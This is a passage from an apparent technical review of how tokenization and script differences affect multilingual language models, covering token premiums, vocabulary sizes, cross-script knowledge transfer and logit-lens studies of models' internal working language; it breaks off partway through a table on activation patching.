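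The size of a text in bytes depends on how many characters the script needs as well as how many bytes each character takes. A Korean character takes three bytes but represents a whole syllable, which offsets most of the extra bytes. Chinese needs about a third as many characters as English, and Petrov and colleagues found that it takes 0.93 times as many bytes overall.

The exact values depend on the text. Petrov and colleagues measured premiums of 3.51 for Burmese and 1.60 for Arabic on the FLORES sentences. Arnett and colleagues averaged the ratios of individual sentence pairs from a much larger and less carefully matched collection, which may exaggerate the highest premiums. Languages still rank similarly in the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.92.

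Much of the extra length is repetition, such as the E0 byte that starts every Devanagari character. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the text with gzip, a byte premium of 4.0 fell to about 1.7. Merges can remove the same kind of repetition, so a high byte premium doesn't have to lead to a high token count.

### How merging widens or narrows the difference

Petrov and colleagues define a token premium in the same way, as the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its translation needs in another. It follows from the definitions that

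token premium = byte premium × (English bytes per token / other language's bytes per token).

The next table compares token premiums relative to English on FLORES. The last column treats every byte as a token, so it shows the premium before any merging. XLM-R is a 2019 model trained on about 100 languages.

| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | XLM-R | Bytes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.01 | 1.64 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
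| Bulgarian | 5.51 | 2.64 | 1.16 | 1.89 |
| Mandarin (simplified) | 3.21 | 1.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Japanese | 3.00 | 2.30 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| Standard Arabic | 4.40 | 3.04 | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| Shan | 18.76 | 15.05 | 4.43 | 3.94 |

In GPT-2 and GPT-4, merging bytes into tokens increased the length of text in every other language relative to English. Bulgarian needs 1.9 times as many bytes as English for the same text but 5.5 times as many GPT-2 tokens, because GPT-2 fits almost three times as many bytes into an English token as into a Bulgarian one. XLM-R's tokenizer gives Bulgarian, Arabic and Japanese nearly the same sequence lengths as English, so their scripts don't force a high token count. However, Shan, a language of Myanmar with little text online, still has a high token count in XLM-R.

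The formula also helps explain why two languages can fare differently under the same tokenizer. Nepali and Odia, a language of eastern India with its own script, have similar byte premiums of 2.42 and 2.51. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports that Llama 3's tokenizer uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word on FLORES, and that its Nepali tokens hold about as many bytes as its English ones (4.84 and 4.90). Nearly all of its Nepali premium must therefore come from UTF-8. For Odia, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports 16.78 tokens per word with the same tokenizer, which has learned almost no merges for the script.

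### Less content in the context window

A model's context window limits how many tokens it can process at once. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports that Llama 3's tokenizer produces 16.6 million tokens from the FLORES test sentences in 204 language versions. That is about 80 tokens per sentence, compared with 27 in English. Llama 3.1 8B's 128,000-token window would hold about 4,800 of the English sentences but only 1,600 in the average language version.

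A context window holds less text in scripts that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 uses 1.23 tokens per English word and 11.9 per Amharic word. At those rates, its 128,000-token window holds about 104,000 words of English but fewer than 11,000 of Amharic.

However, ratios based on words can overstate the loss. Somide divides a language's tokens per word by the English figure and treats the result as the extra tokens needed for the same meaning, but this is correct only if both languages use the same number of words. Amharic often uses fewer words because it attaches to a word what English expresses with a separate pronoun or preposition. Llama 3 uses 3.0 times as many tokens per word in Nepali as in English, but the byte figures above imply only about 2.5 times as many for the same content.

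### Less content per training token

Developers usually plan training in tokens, so a language with a high token premium gets less content from the same share of training tokens. A billion Llama 3 tokens cover about 4.9 gigabytes of English or 4.8 gigabytes of Nepali. Adjusted for the byte premium, the Nepali text has only as much content as 2 gigabytes of English. GPT-4's tokenizer has a token premium of 12.5 for Odia, so a billion tokens of Odia would contain 8% as much content as a billion tokens of English.

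Measuring data in bytes hides a similar shortfall. Arnett and colleagues estimate that 1 gigabyte of Georgian has the content of about 230 megabytes of English. They tested whether dividing the size of a language's training data by this ratio, called the byte premium, gives a better measure of how much data there is, using scores from ten models, including the 7B-class BLOOM 7.1B and XGLM 7.5B. The adjusted amounts predicted performance slightly better than the reported ones, but the improvement could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

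This loss matters only if more text exists in the language for the developer to use.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

When a tokenizer has few merges for a script, a single character can take two or three tokens. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokenizer needs three tokens for more than 65% of kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. The same tokenizer uses one token for English "you" but nine for a Shan word with the same meaning, which is written with a consonant and three marks.

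These fragments have no meaning of their own. The fragment E0 A4 from the worked example begins 64 different characters, so it indicates little more than that the text is probably in Devanagari. Shani and colleagues point out that a model can treat unrelated characters as partly similar only because they share bytes. A merge can also join the last byte of one character to the first byte of the next, producing a token that contains neither character in full. When the model writes, it must produce every fragment in the right order, since an incomplete sequence isn't valid text.

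Such fragments are common in Odia. Llama 3.1 uses nearly 17 tokens per Odia word, which is close to one token per byte, and every Odia character takes three bytes.

### Vocabulary size from Llama 2 to Qwen3.5

Llama 2's vocabulary had 32,000 entries. Shani and colleagues put the number needed to cover every Unicode character at about 130,000, before adding any whole words, so Llama 2 had to leave most characters as bytes. Llama 3 raised the total to 128,256 in 2024, and Gemma 2 had 256,000. The table gives Somide's counts of tokens per word for tokenizers of the Llama 3 generation and later. Every figure in a column comes from the same sentences. (Some of these tokenizers belong to larger models, but a tokenizer's counts don't depend on the size of the model.)

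| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English | Swahili (Latin) | Yoruba (Latin) | Amharic (Ethiopic) | N'Ko (N'Ko) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 128,000 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| Mistral Tekken | 131,000 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 | 152,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 4 | 200,000 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 255,000 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
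| Gemma 4 | 262,000 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 10.7 |

Tokens per word changed little for English and the two African languages in Latin script, but fell from 11.9 to 3.0 for Amharic. Vocabulary size alone doesn't explain the drop, since Aya Expanse has 100,000 more entries than Qwen3 but needs 50% more tokens for Amharic. For N'Ko, a West African script, even Gemma 4 gains almost nothing from its large vocabulary, while Qwen3 does much better with a smaller one. Somide concludes that the result depends on whether the vocabulary includes the script's own characters and sequences.

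Some tokenizers also split text in Indian scripts into many tokens. Across 11 languages, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* reports an average of 10.43 tokens per word for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.36 for Qwen3-8B and 2.70 for Gemma 3. For Thai, *Tokka-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 uses 0.37 tokens per character, so an average token covers nearly three characters, or about eight bytes.

A larger vocabulary can widen the difference in token counts between languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) tested a version of byte-pair encoding designed to limit the disadvantage of the worst-served language. As the vocabulary grew from 45,000 to 135,000 entries, the difference between English and Southeast Asian languages grew by 36%, because English gained more from the added merges.

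Recent small models have moved towards vocabularies of 250,000 entries. Alibaba expanded Qwen's from 150,000 to 250,000 with Qwen3.5, and estimated that this would speed up processing by 10 to 60% in most languages, according to the technology news site The Decoder. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B still uses disproportionately many tokens for non-Latin scripts, though fewer than Qwen3 in several languages. Cohere's Tiny Aya, with 3.35 billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 262,000. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model uses the fewest tokens per character, or nearly the fewest, in most scripts when compared with Gemma 3, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, with an especially large advantage in Khmer, Telugu, Gujarati and Ethiopic.

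A large vocabulary takes up a larger share of a small model's parameters because every entry needs its own vector. In Tiny Aya, these vectors use about 0.5 billion parameters, roughly 15% of the model. In a 7B-class model with 4,096 numbers per vector, such as Llama 3.1 8B, a vocabulary of 32,000 would need 0.13 billion parameters and one of 250,000 would need about 1 billion. Models that keep a separate set of vectors for output need twice as many. A later section covers how developers can divide a vocabulary more evenly without simply enlarging it.

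### Does high fertility mean low accuracy?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the tokenizer. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models with the same design and training data but different tokenizers. The models had 1.27 billion parameters, far fewer than the 7B class. Her main analysis covers 29 tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. She scored each model's text predictions in bits per byte, which is comparable across tokenizers and lower when predictions are better.

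Within a given language, models predicted text worse when their tokenizers had higher fertility. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between these tokenizers) added 0.018 bits per byte, or about 1.5% of a typical score. Splitting characters across tokens had a similar effect, at 0.014 bits per byte. Both effects were consistent but small, although these tokenizers differed less than Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 do on Amharic.

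The effect on task performance was weaker. In a test where models had to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, Meister found no reliable effect of fertility. Models whose tokenizers split more characters did slightly worse, losing about half a percentage point per standard deviation. The models were too small to do better than guessing on Belebele, so the experiment can't show whether fertility affects reading comprehension.

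Two of her other results argue against judging a tokenizer by its token counts alone:

- Across all 215 FLORES+ language versions, 184 of which were absent from training, tokenizers with higher fertility had better prediction scores. Meister suggests that a model is suitably uncertain when it sees short byte fragments, whereas longer tokens learned from other languages lead it to confident mistakes.
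- The tokenizer with the most equal token counts across languages had one of the worst prediction scores among comparable tokenizers. Its entries for low-resource languages may have appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn them well, although she didn't test this.

Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. Somide compared GPT-4o's accuracy with its tokenizer's premium in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation (0.04). Amharic had by far the highest premium, 7.4, but scored 59%, while Wolof, which uses Latin script, had a premium of only 1.5 and scored 37%. GPT-4o is a closed model, and Amharic was the only non-Latin language in the comparison, so the result is weak evidence about scripts in general. But it does show that efficient tokenization can't make up for a lack of training text.

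*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) tested models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Gemma 2 had the lowest fertility (tokens per word) but predicted the text worst, while Llama 3.2 predicted it best despite splitting words more. The models differ in much besides their tokenizers, so fertility wasn't a reliable way to choose between them.

Llama 3.1 8B uses about a quarter as many tokens per word in Yoruba as in Amharic, but by the estimates given earlier, its comprehension of both languages is very poor. Scarce text can cause both many tokens per word and low accuracy, since a language that is rare in the tokenizer's sample is usually rare in the model's training data too. Tokenization can also have a large effect of its own. Meister cites a 2021 study by Rust and colleagues in which replacing a multilingual tokenizer with one built for a single language improved results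 on nearly every task. The gain was comparable to the effect of the amount of training data in that language.

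## Why does knowledge learned in English fail to cross into other scripts?

A model that has read about a fact only in English can answer a question about it in Amharic only if its learning carries over between the two languages, which is called cross-lingual transfer. Transfer is weaker between languages with different scripts, a pattern that researchers call the script barrier. In the most closely controlled experiment so far, seeing a fact in English or Arabic helped a small model answer in the other language only about 1% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. Much of the failure occurs because the two languages share no tokens.

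### Why languages with little text depend on transfer

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo 1.7 7B at regular intervals throughout pretraining on the same 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages and seven scripts. It also counted the training documents that mentioned both halves of each fact ("France" and "Paris").

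By the end of training, the model's chance of recalling a fact correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of how often the fact appeared in the training data. The model did recall some facts that were rare in a given language, mainly when they were common in English, but this was limited and happened mostly for questions about names.

When a language has little text, most facts appear in it rarely or never. If there is no more text to add, a model can learn those facts only through transfer from other languages. Liu and colleagues found signs that this transfer depends on script. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean typically stopped improving within the first 2,000 of 400,000 training steps. Accuracy in Greek also levelled off early, although Greek is distantly related to English. Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses Latin letters, kept improving, as did French, Spanish and Catalan.

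Spelling may explain part of this pattern. "Paris" is spelled the same in English, French and Turkish, so a model can give the right answer in all three without connecting two different names.

### One stored fact or several copies

A model that answers a question correctly in two languages may have stored the fact once for both or separately for each. To distinguish these cases, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, edited the parameters of older 7B-class models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and BLOOM 7B. They made a model give a chosen wrong answer in one language, then asked it the same question in 12 others. If an edit in English also produced the wrong answer in French, the model was probably using the same stored fact for both languages.

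When a fact was edited in one language, the change spread mainly to languages in the same script. In Mistral 7B, an edit carried over to another language in the same script 37.6% of the time on average. Between scripts, the highest average for any model was 8.4%, in BLOOM. Models often gave matching answers in Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic, yet edits in one of these languages rarely affected the others, which suggests that the models had learned the same facts separately in different languages.

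When a model stores facts separately for each language, it can't use much of what it has learned in one language to answer questions in another. On average, the models answered 42.5% of the questions correctly in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one.

Script isn't the only influence on whether a model shares facts between languages. Ifergan and colleagues group Hindi and Bengali together as Devanagari languages, but Bengali has its own script. Edits to facts still spread between the two fairly often in BLOOM and Mistral, so related languages can evidently share some facts even when their scripts differ.

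### Planting invented facts

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts so that they could control how often each one appeared in a model's training data in each language. One fact is about a spice called Arqous that comes from celery stalks. They used a language model to restate each fact in 200 to 300 short texts per language.

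They then mixed these texts into the ordinary training data and pretrained bilingual models on it from scratch. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and the experiment covered all 16 combinations. Afterwards, they tested the models on every fact with multiple-choice questions in both languages.

For each language, the team fitted the equation

accuracy = *a* + *b*₁ × (appearances in the same language) + *b*₂ × (appearances in the other language).

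Here *b*₁ is the accuracy gained each time a fact appears in the language of the question, and *b*₂ is the gain when it appears in the other language. The cross-lingual equivalence score is

score = 100 × *b*₂ / *b*₁,

averaged over the two directions. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in either language is equally useful, and 0% means that reading it in the other language doesn't help at all. Because the score is a ratio, a model can't raise it just by learning all facts better.

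In a model with 360 million parameters, 1,000 appearances of a fact in English raised accuracy on English questions by about 49 percentage points. The same number of appearances in Arabic raised it by about 0.3 points, or 0.6% as much. Averaged over both directions, this ratio was 0.9%. It was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for a 7B model trained on English and Arabic.

The higher score at 7B is weak evidence that size helps. The 95% confidence interval for the small English–Arabic model runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, and Gaber and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences of a few points. They also trained each model only once. They trained their 7B model on about 140 billion tokens, far fewer than the 2 trillion used for Llama 2.

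The small bilingual model predicted English text slightly better than one trained on only the English half of the data, so it had learned something useful from Arabic, though it had not learned the facts.

Two common remedies also failed in the small English–Arabic model. Randomly replacing words in the training text with their translations gave a score of 2.2% at best. Adding a training objective that pulled the model's internal states for matching passages closer together gave 2.5%.

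### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, vocabulary and script as well as in their tokens. To isolate the effect of tokens, Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic with a second copy of English. They added 65,536, the size of the vocabulary, to every token number in the copy, so token 500 became token 66,036. The words, grammar and token boundaries stayed the same, so the model only had to learn that the two sets of tokens meant the same things.

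Knowledge learned in English did not cross into other scripts. The score was −2.6% at 360M and −1.5% at 7B, both effectively zero given the measurement noise. Training two copies of the 360M model on text that differed only in the invented facts gave a score of −0.1%.

The model had learned much the same relationships between words in each copy, but pretraining hadn't connected the two vocabularies. The embeddings of matching tokens (the vectors that represent them inside the model) were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01. A single mathematical transformation of one set of embeddings raised the similarity to 0.56, showing that the two sets had a similar structure.

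The team then forced matching tokens to share part of their embeddings. The score was 8.6% when the tokens shared 20% of each embedding and 82.7% when they shared 50%. Completely sharing only the most frequent 2% of tokens between the two copies also worked well, with a score of 59.9%. Those tokens make up about half of ordinary text.

When the two members of each matching pair started with the same embedding but could change separately during training, the result was 78.6%. The embeddings of some pairs had diverged during training, even though their meanings were identical.

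*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect for grammar in much smaller models. It tested whether a model would make the verb in phrases like "dogs on the donkey play" agree with its subject ("dogs") or with the nearest noun ("donkey"). The models were trained first on text containing evidence for the correct rule, then on English text without it.

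When both texts were in English and used the same tokens, evidence for the rule in the first text raised accuracy by 5.5 points. When the two texts used separate tokens, the rule failed to transfer. When the first text was in German, Russian or Japanese, accuracy rose by only 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 points, respectively. Script alone can't explain those small differences, because the Japanese text has very few sentences that demonstrate the rule.

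### Why a fairer tokenizer isn't enough

Separate tokens are a different problem from high token counts. A developer can give Arabic enough vocabulary entries to keep its token count low, but the Arabic tokens will still differ from the English ones.

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested whether a fairer division of the vocabulary improves transfer. They pretrained 39 models with 1 billion parameters on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese, either alone or with English as one of a pair. Every tokenizer had about 64,000 entries, but the team trained them on text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. The 419-language tokenizer left few entries for any one language. It imitated the tokenizer from a study of scaling laws for transfer, which a later section covers.

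Fairer tokenizers considerably improved alignment in the early and middle layers, as measured by MEXA, which scores how closely a model matches sentences with their translations. In the English–German models, for example, alignment first reached 0.90 in layer 10 with the two-language tokenizer, compared with layer 13 with the 419-language one.

Transfer hardly changed. To measure it, the team compared a bilingual model with one trained only on the partner language, after both had read the same number of tokens in that language:

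transfer = (*L*ₘₒₙₒ − *L*ᵦᵢ) / *L*ₘₒₙₒ.

*L* is the model's error in predicting text in the partner language, so a positive result means adding English helped. The average was −0.2% with the 419-language tokenizer and about −0.7% with each of the other tokenizers, and those differences were small enough to be due to chance. With every tokenizer, French benefited most from English, German was roughly unaffected, and Arabic and Chinese did slightly worse than without it.

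These results fit those of Gaber and colleagues, because a language can have a fair share of the vocabulary and still have few tokens in common with another language. Gaber's team trained each tokenizer on equal amounts of text in its two languages, so Arabic had a fair share, but facts still didn't cross. German and French share many names and word fragments with English under any tokenizer, which could explain their better transfer, although von Rad and colleagues didn't test this directly.

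The two studies measured different things, however. Von Rad's transfer score reflects how well a model predicts text, not whether it can recall a particular fact. The team tested factual recall separately, using questions that a model answered correctly in both English and another language. They switched off the 100 neurons most important for a fact in English, then compared how much this harmed the other language's answer with the effect of switching off that language's own most important neurons.

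With the 419-language tokenizer, the cross-language harm was 10% of the same-language harm in Arabic and 34% in French. With the two-language tokenizers, these figures rose to 33% and 56%, while the figure for Chinese changed little. Fairer tokenizers therefore seem to increase sharing of some facts. But the test leaves out every fact the model could recall in only one language, where transfer matters most.

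The study has only two language pairs on each side, so it can't fully separate script from other differences, such as German and French being more closely related to English than Arabic and Chinese are. All five languages have plenty of text, and the team trained each model only once. The results are good evidence that an unfair tokenizer isn't the whole cause of the script barrier, but they don't show how large the barrier would be for Khmer or Amharic in a 7B-class model.

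### Replacing words with their translations

If separate tokens block transfer, giving words with the same meaning the same tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues tried this by replacing each Arabic word with an English one from a large dictionary but keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. An Arabic sentence meaning "the small boy used a dictionary" became "used the boy the small dictionary".

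Software can reverse the process, so users would still read and write ordinary Arabic. If two Arabic words have the same English translation, one gets a number, as in "dog1". Words missing from the dictionary are spelled in Latin letters, but the dictionary covered 99.7% of the words in the Arabic training text.

| Languages | Model size | Original script | Word-by-word translation |
|---|---|---|---|
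| English and Arabic | 360M | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic | 7B | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English and Russian | 360M | 1.9% | 23.3% |

The improvement depended on matching meanings. When the team shuffled the dictionary so that Arabic words received unrelated English ones, the score in the small model fell to 3.0%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave −0.3%. This agrees with the earlier evidence that romanization helps mainly when it produces a word the model already knows. (A later section covers pretraining on romanized text.)

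Even with translation, transfer remained far from complete. The next table compares transfer between the two copies of English with transfer between English and translated Arabic, as matching tokens are made to share more of their embeddings.

| Share of each embedding in common | Two copies of English | English and translated Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% | 9.6% |
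| 99% | 99.1% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 12.6% |

Sharing half of each embedding almost solved the transfer problem between two copies of English but did very little for Arabic. Separate tokens are enough to block transfer. Even without them, transfer to Arabic is harder because words rarely have exact equivalents in another language, the dictionary contains errors, and Arabic grammar differs from English grammar.

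The method also helped less with transfer from English to Arabic, the direction that matters most to Arabic speakers. For answering in Arabic, facts read in English were only 7.3% as useful as facts read in Arabic. In the other direction, the figure was 17.9%.

Translation made the Arabic text about 30% longer in tokens, which raises the cost of running the model. Because translated words look identical to English ones, the model also cannot distinguish which language it is writing, so the software has to fix the output language in advance. Keeping 1% of each embedding separate lets the model distinguish the languages but slightly reduces transfer.

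The size of the benefit is uncertain too. The score assumes that every appearance of a fact adds the same amount of accuracy, although the first few hundred add much more than later ones. Gaber and colleagues also tried an equation that allows for this and fits the data better. With that equation, the small English–Arabic model scored 0.15% before translation and 0.49% afterwards, when 1,000 appearances in the other language would be worth about five in the language of the question. They prefer the simpler equation because the better-fitting one can't estimate transfer reliably. Translation raises the score under both equations, but by very different amounts.

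### Real facts in Persian

Real facts can appear in training data far more often than the invented ones did, and some do cross into other scripts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took an English model with 572 million parameters and trained it further on Persian, which uses a form of the Arabic script. For one version, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, so the model could have learned those facts only from English.

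| Training | Accuracy on Persian questions |
|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% |
| English, then Persian without the subjects | 32.4% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% |

Each question had five plausible answers, so random guessing would score 20%. Without the Persian text that contained the relevant facts, the model kept about a third of the improvement that Persian training had brought. Removing a similar amount of unrelated Persian text didn't lower accuracy, so the missing facts caused the drop.

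The model's accuracy in Persian depended heavily on how often a subject appeared in English. For subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times, the model did little better in Persian than the English-only version, even on facts it could answer in English. For subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, it could also answer in Persian about half of the facts it could answer in English. This may partly explain the very low scores for invented facts, none of which appeared much more than 1,000 times in either language.

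Transfer from English helps least with local knowledge. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world appeared a median of 284 times in the English text, compared with 196,000 for internationally known subjects. Among the facts the model got right in English, it also got 41.5% of the international ones right in Persian, but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones.

### Matching names across scripts

A name can look very different in another script, and an obscure one may have no agreed spelling there. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, studied this problem in five models with 30 to 235 billion parameters, all much larger than the 7B class. They used two sets of questions about local knowledge and labelled each question with the language in which the relevant fact was most likely to appear online. A typical example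 would be an English question about a Serbian monastery.

The team estimated the effect of script while controlling for the model, the source language and the model's Belebele score in the question's language. Accuracy was 12.1 percentage points higher on one set and 13.3 on the other when the question and its source shared a script. Once the team had accounted for script, sharing a language family, or even the same language, made no clear difference.

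Part of this effect could come from translation errors in the questions, which may be more common when rare names change script. A second experiment avoided that problem by testing the same questions twice. Three of the models began their written reasoning with the question's key names, spelled as in the source language.

This raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they matched. It closed about a quarter of the gap between the two kinds of question, before any adjustment for other factors. Failure to recognize names therefore accounts for part of the script barrier, but not most of it.

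Bandarkar and colleagues then trained two of the models to reason about what a strangely spelled name might refer to before answering. One training example includes the inference that "Dzeelda" in a Hungarian question probably means the video game *Zelda*. With only 387 examples, Qwen3-30B improved from 15.1% to 16.3% on questions in non-Latin scripts and from 20.1% to 20.8% on those in Latin script. The training was meant to teach a way of reasoning, not new facts, so the small gain suggests that the model already contained some of the answers but had failed to connect them with the names in the questions.

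## Why can a model find the answer and still fail to write it?

A model's middle layers can contain the right answer even when its final output is wrong. In a test of single-word translation, two 8-billion-parameter models often reached the right concept in another language, most often English, but then failed to express it in the requested language. This failure accounted for more than half of the errors in most language pairs. Other experiments have found components that control which script a model writes in, but changing the script doesn't by itself correct a wrong answer.

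### Reading the middle layers

Each layer of a model produces a vector for every token, and the vector from the last layer determines the next token. All these vectors have the same length, so a researcher can take one from a middle layer and decode it as if it came from the last. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in 2020.

For an input *x*, the lens gives the following probabilities for the next token at layer *i*:

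*p*ᵢ = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*ᵢ(*x*))).

Here *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the vector from layer *i* at the last position of the input, and "norm" rescales it as the model would before producing output. The matrix *W* has one row for each vocabulary entry, and multiplying by it gives every entry a score, called a logit. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With only two entries and scores of 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 88% and 12%.

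The lens can't decode information that a middle-layer vector carries only for later layers to use. Training doesn't prepare intermediate layers to be read directly, so results from early layers can be meaningless. The lens also works poorly when the tokenizer splits a script into bytes, because a fragment of a character doesn't identify a word. Even a clear result doesn't prove that the model goes on to use the word.

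### English as a working language

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked for the Chinese for "fleur" (flower). In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The pattern was the same in all three sizes of Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and in early tests of Mistral 7B.

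Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model has read so much English. Most of a middle-layer vector had little to do with predicting any particular token, so they don't conclude that the model translates everything into English and back, even though it looks that way.

Llama 2 also seemed to rely less on English when the target word was a single token. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. When the model had to repeat a word, the Chinese word became more probable at the same time as the English one, but in Russian, French and German the English word still became probable first. Splitting a word into several tokens may make a model rely more on English, although these languages differ in other ways too.

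The working language depends on training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese, and found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers on. Qwen3 produced many Chinese tokens and shifted to English earlier than CAT-Thinking.

### The translation barrier

Bafna, Li and colleagues used the lens in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) to measure how often a model finds a concept but can't express it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Cohere's Aya-23-8B on 400 common words, split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The models translated each word from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, making 108 language pairs. The instructions were always in English, and Google Translate supplied the accepted answers, including synonyms.

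The hypothesis is that a model first identifies the concept and then puts it into the target language, and that the second step causes many of the failures. Bafna and colleagues call this second step, which happens inside the model, "translation". Some of their examples show the two steps. When a model had to translate the Spanish "lento" (slow) into Uzbek, one of its last layers produced the Vietnamese word for "slow". In a translation from Hindi to Turkish, another layer produced the Korean word for "animal" with the Turkish plural ending "-lar".

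For each word, the study defines

translation loss = best score at any earlier layer − score of the final answer.

Each score is 1 or 0. An earlier layer scores 1 if its output matches an accepted translation in any language except the source. The final answer scores 1 only if it matches an accepted translation in the target language. The share of failures due to translation is then

translation loss proportion = total translation loss / number of wrong final answers.

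Suppose a model translates ten Spanish words into Marathi and gets four right. An earlier layer had the right concept for each of those four, so their loss is 1 − 1 = 0. For five of the six wrong answers, an earlier layer had the right concept, perhaps as an English word, so each has a loss of 1 − 0 = 1. No earlier layer had the right concept for the last word, so its loss is 0 − 0 = 0. The total loss is 5 across six wrong answers, so the proportion is 5/6, or 83%.

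In the real test, translation caused more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. These figures rise to 100% and 90% without pairs that have English as the target or Telugu as the source. English is a special case because a model that already has the English word has little left to translate. The table shows averages over all 36 target languages.

| Source language | Aya: concept found in an earlier layer | Aya: failures due to translation | Llama: final answer correct | Llama: failures due to translation |
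|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 39.8% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 31.6% | 52.1% |

In Telugu, by contrast, Aya found the right concept for only a quarter of the words, so most of its errors came from not interpreting the input correctly. Llama did much better in Telugu, although neither model was tuned for it.

English accounted for 48.5% of the correct outputs in Llama's earlier layers and 30.7% in Aya's. Most of the rest were in languages with plenty of text. The mix of languages was similar whatever the target language, which supports the idea of a shared first step. But the target language had some effect on that step. With Spanish words, Aya found the right concept 33 percentage points more often when the target was English than when it was Amharic.

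### Does the barrier depend on script?

Bafna and colleagues compare languages by how much text they have, not by script. Nineteen of the target languages use Latin script and 17 use other scripts, but they report no averages for the two groups. The individual results they highlight don't consistently favour Latin script. Aya's highest translation loss proportion, 82.3%, was for Spanish into Catalan, a closely related language that also uses Latin script. Llama's highest, 91.1%, was for Spanish into Marathi. Final accuracy was low in both Tamil and Swahili.

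A simple comparison by script would also be unfair, because the number of accepted answers varies between languages. Russian averages 12.9 per word, while Amharic, Telugu and Chinese have only one. The average is 6.8 for the Latin-script languages and 4.7 for the others, so a correct synonym is more likely to count as a failure in a non-Latin script.

The same problem probably inflates the main result. A match at any of nine earlier layers counts, and it can be with any of roughly 200 accepted words across all the languages, while the final answer in Amharic has to match one particular word. Catalan and Marathi, the two languages with the highest proportions, average only 1.4 and 2.3 accepted answers per word. Fluent speakers rated the Polish and Turkish word lists highly, but those lists have about ten answers per word, so the ratings are weak evidence of the quality of the shortest lists.

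Single words are also much simpler than ordinary writing. To write a sentence, a model has to handle grammar and word order as well as vocabulary, and it may find some concepts only after it has started writing. Bafna and colleagues give a few examples from sentence translation in which earlier layers mix English and Chinese words before the final layer produces fluent Chinese, but they don't measure how often this process fails.

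### Testing the order of the steps

Decoding a layer can't show what causes the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. They tested base versions of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

The researchers began with sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the vector at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. Then they repeated the test with a vector from an unrelated sentence. If the unrelated vector had the same effect, the effect couldn't come from the first sentence's content. The table shows the layer at which each kind of information began to affect the output.

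| Model | Number of layers | English as the default | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
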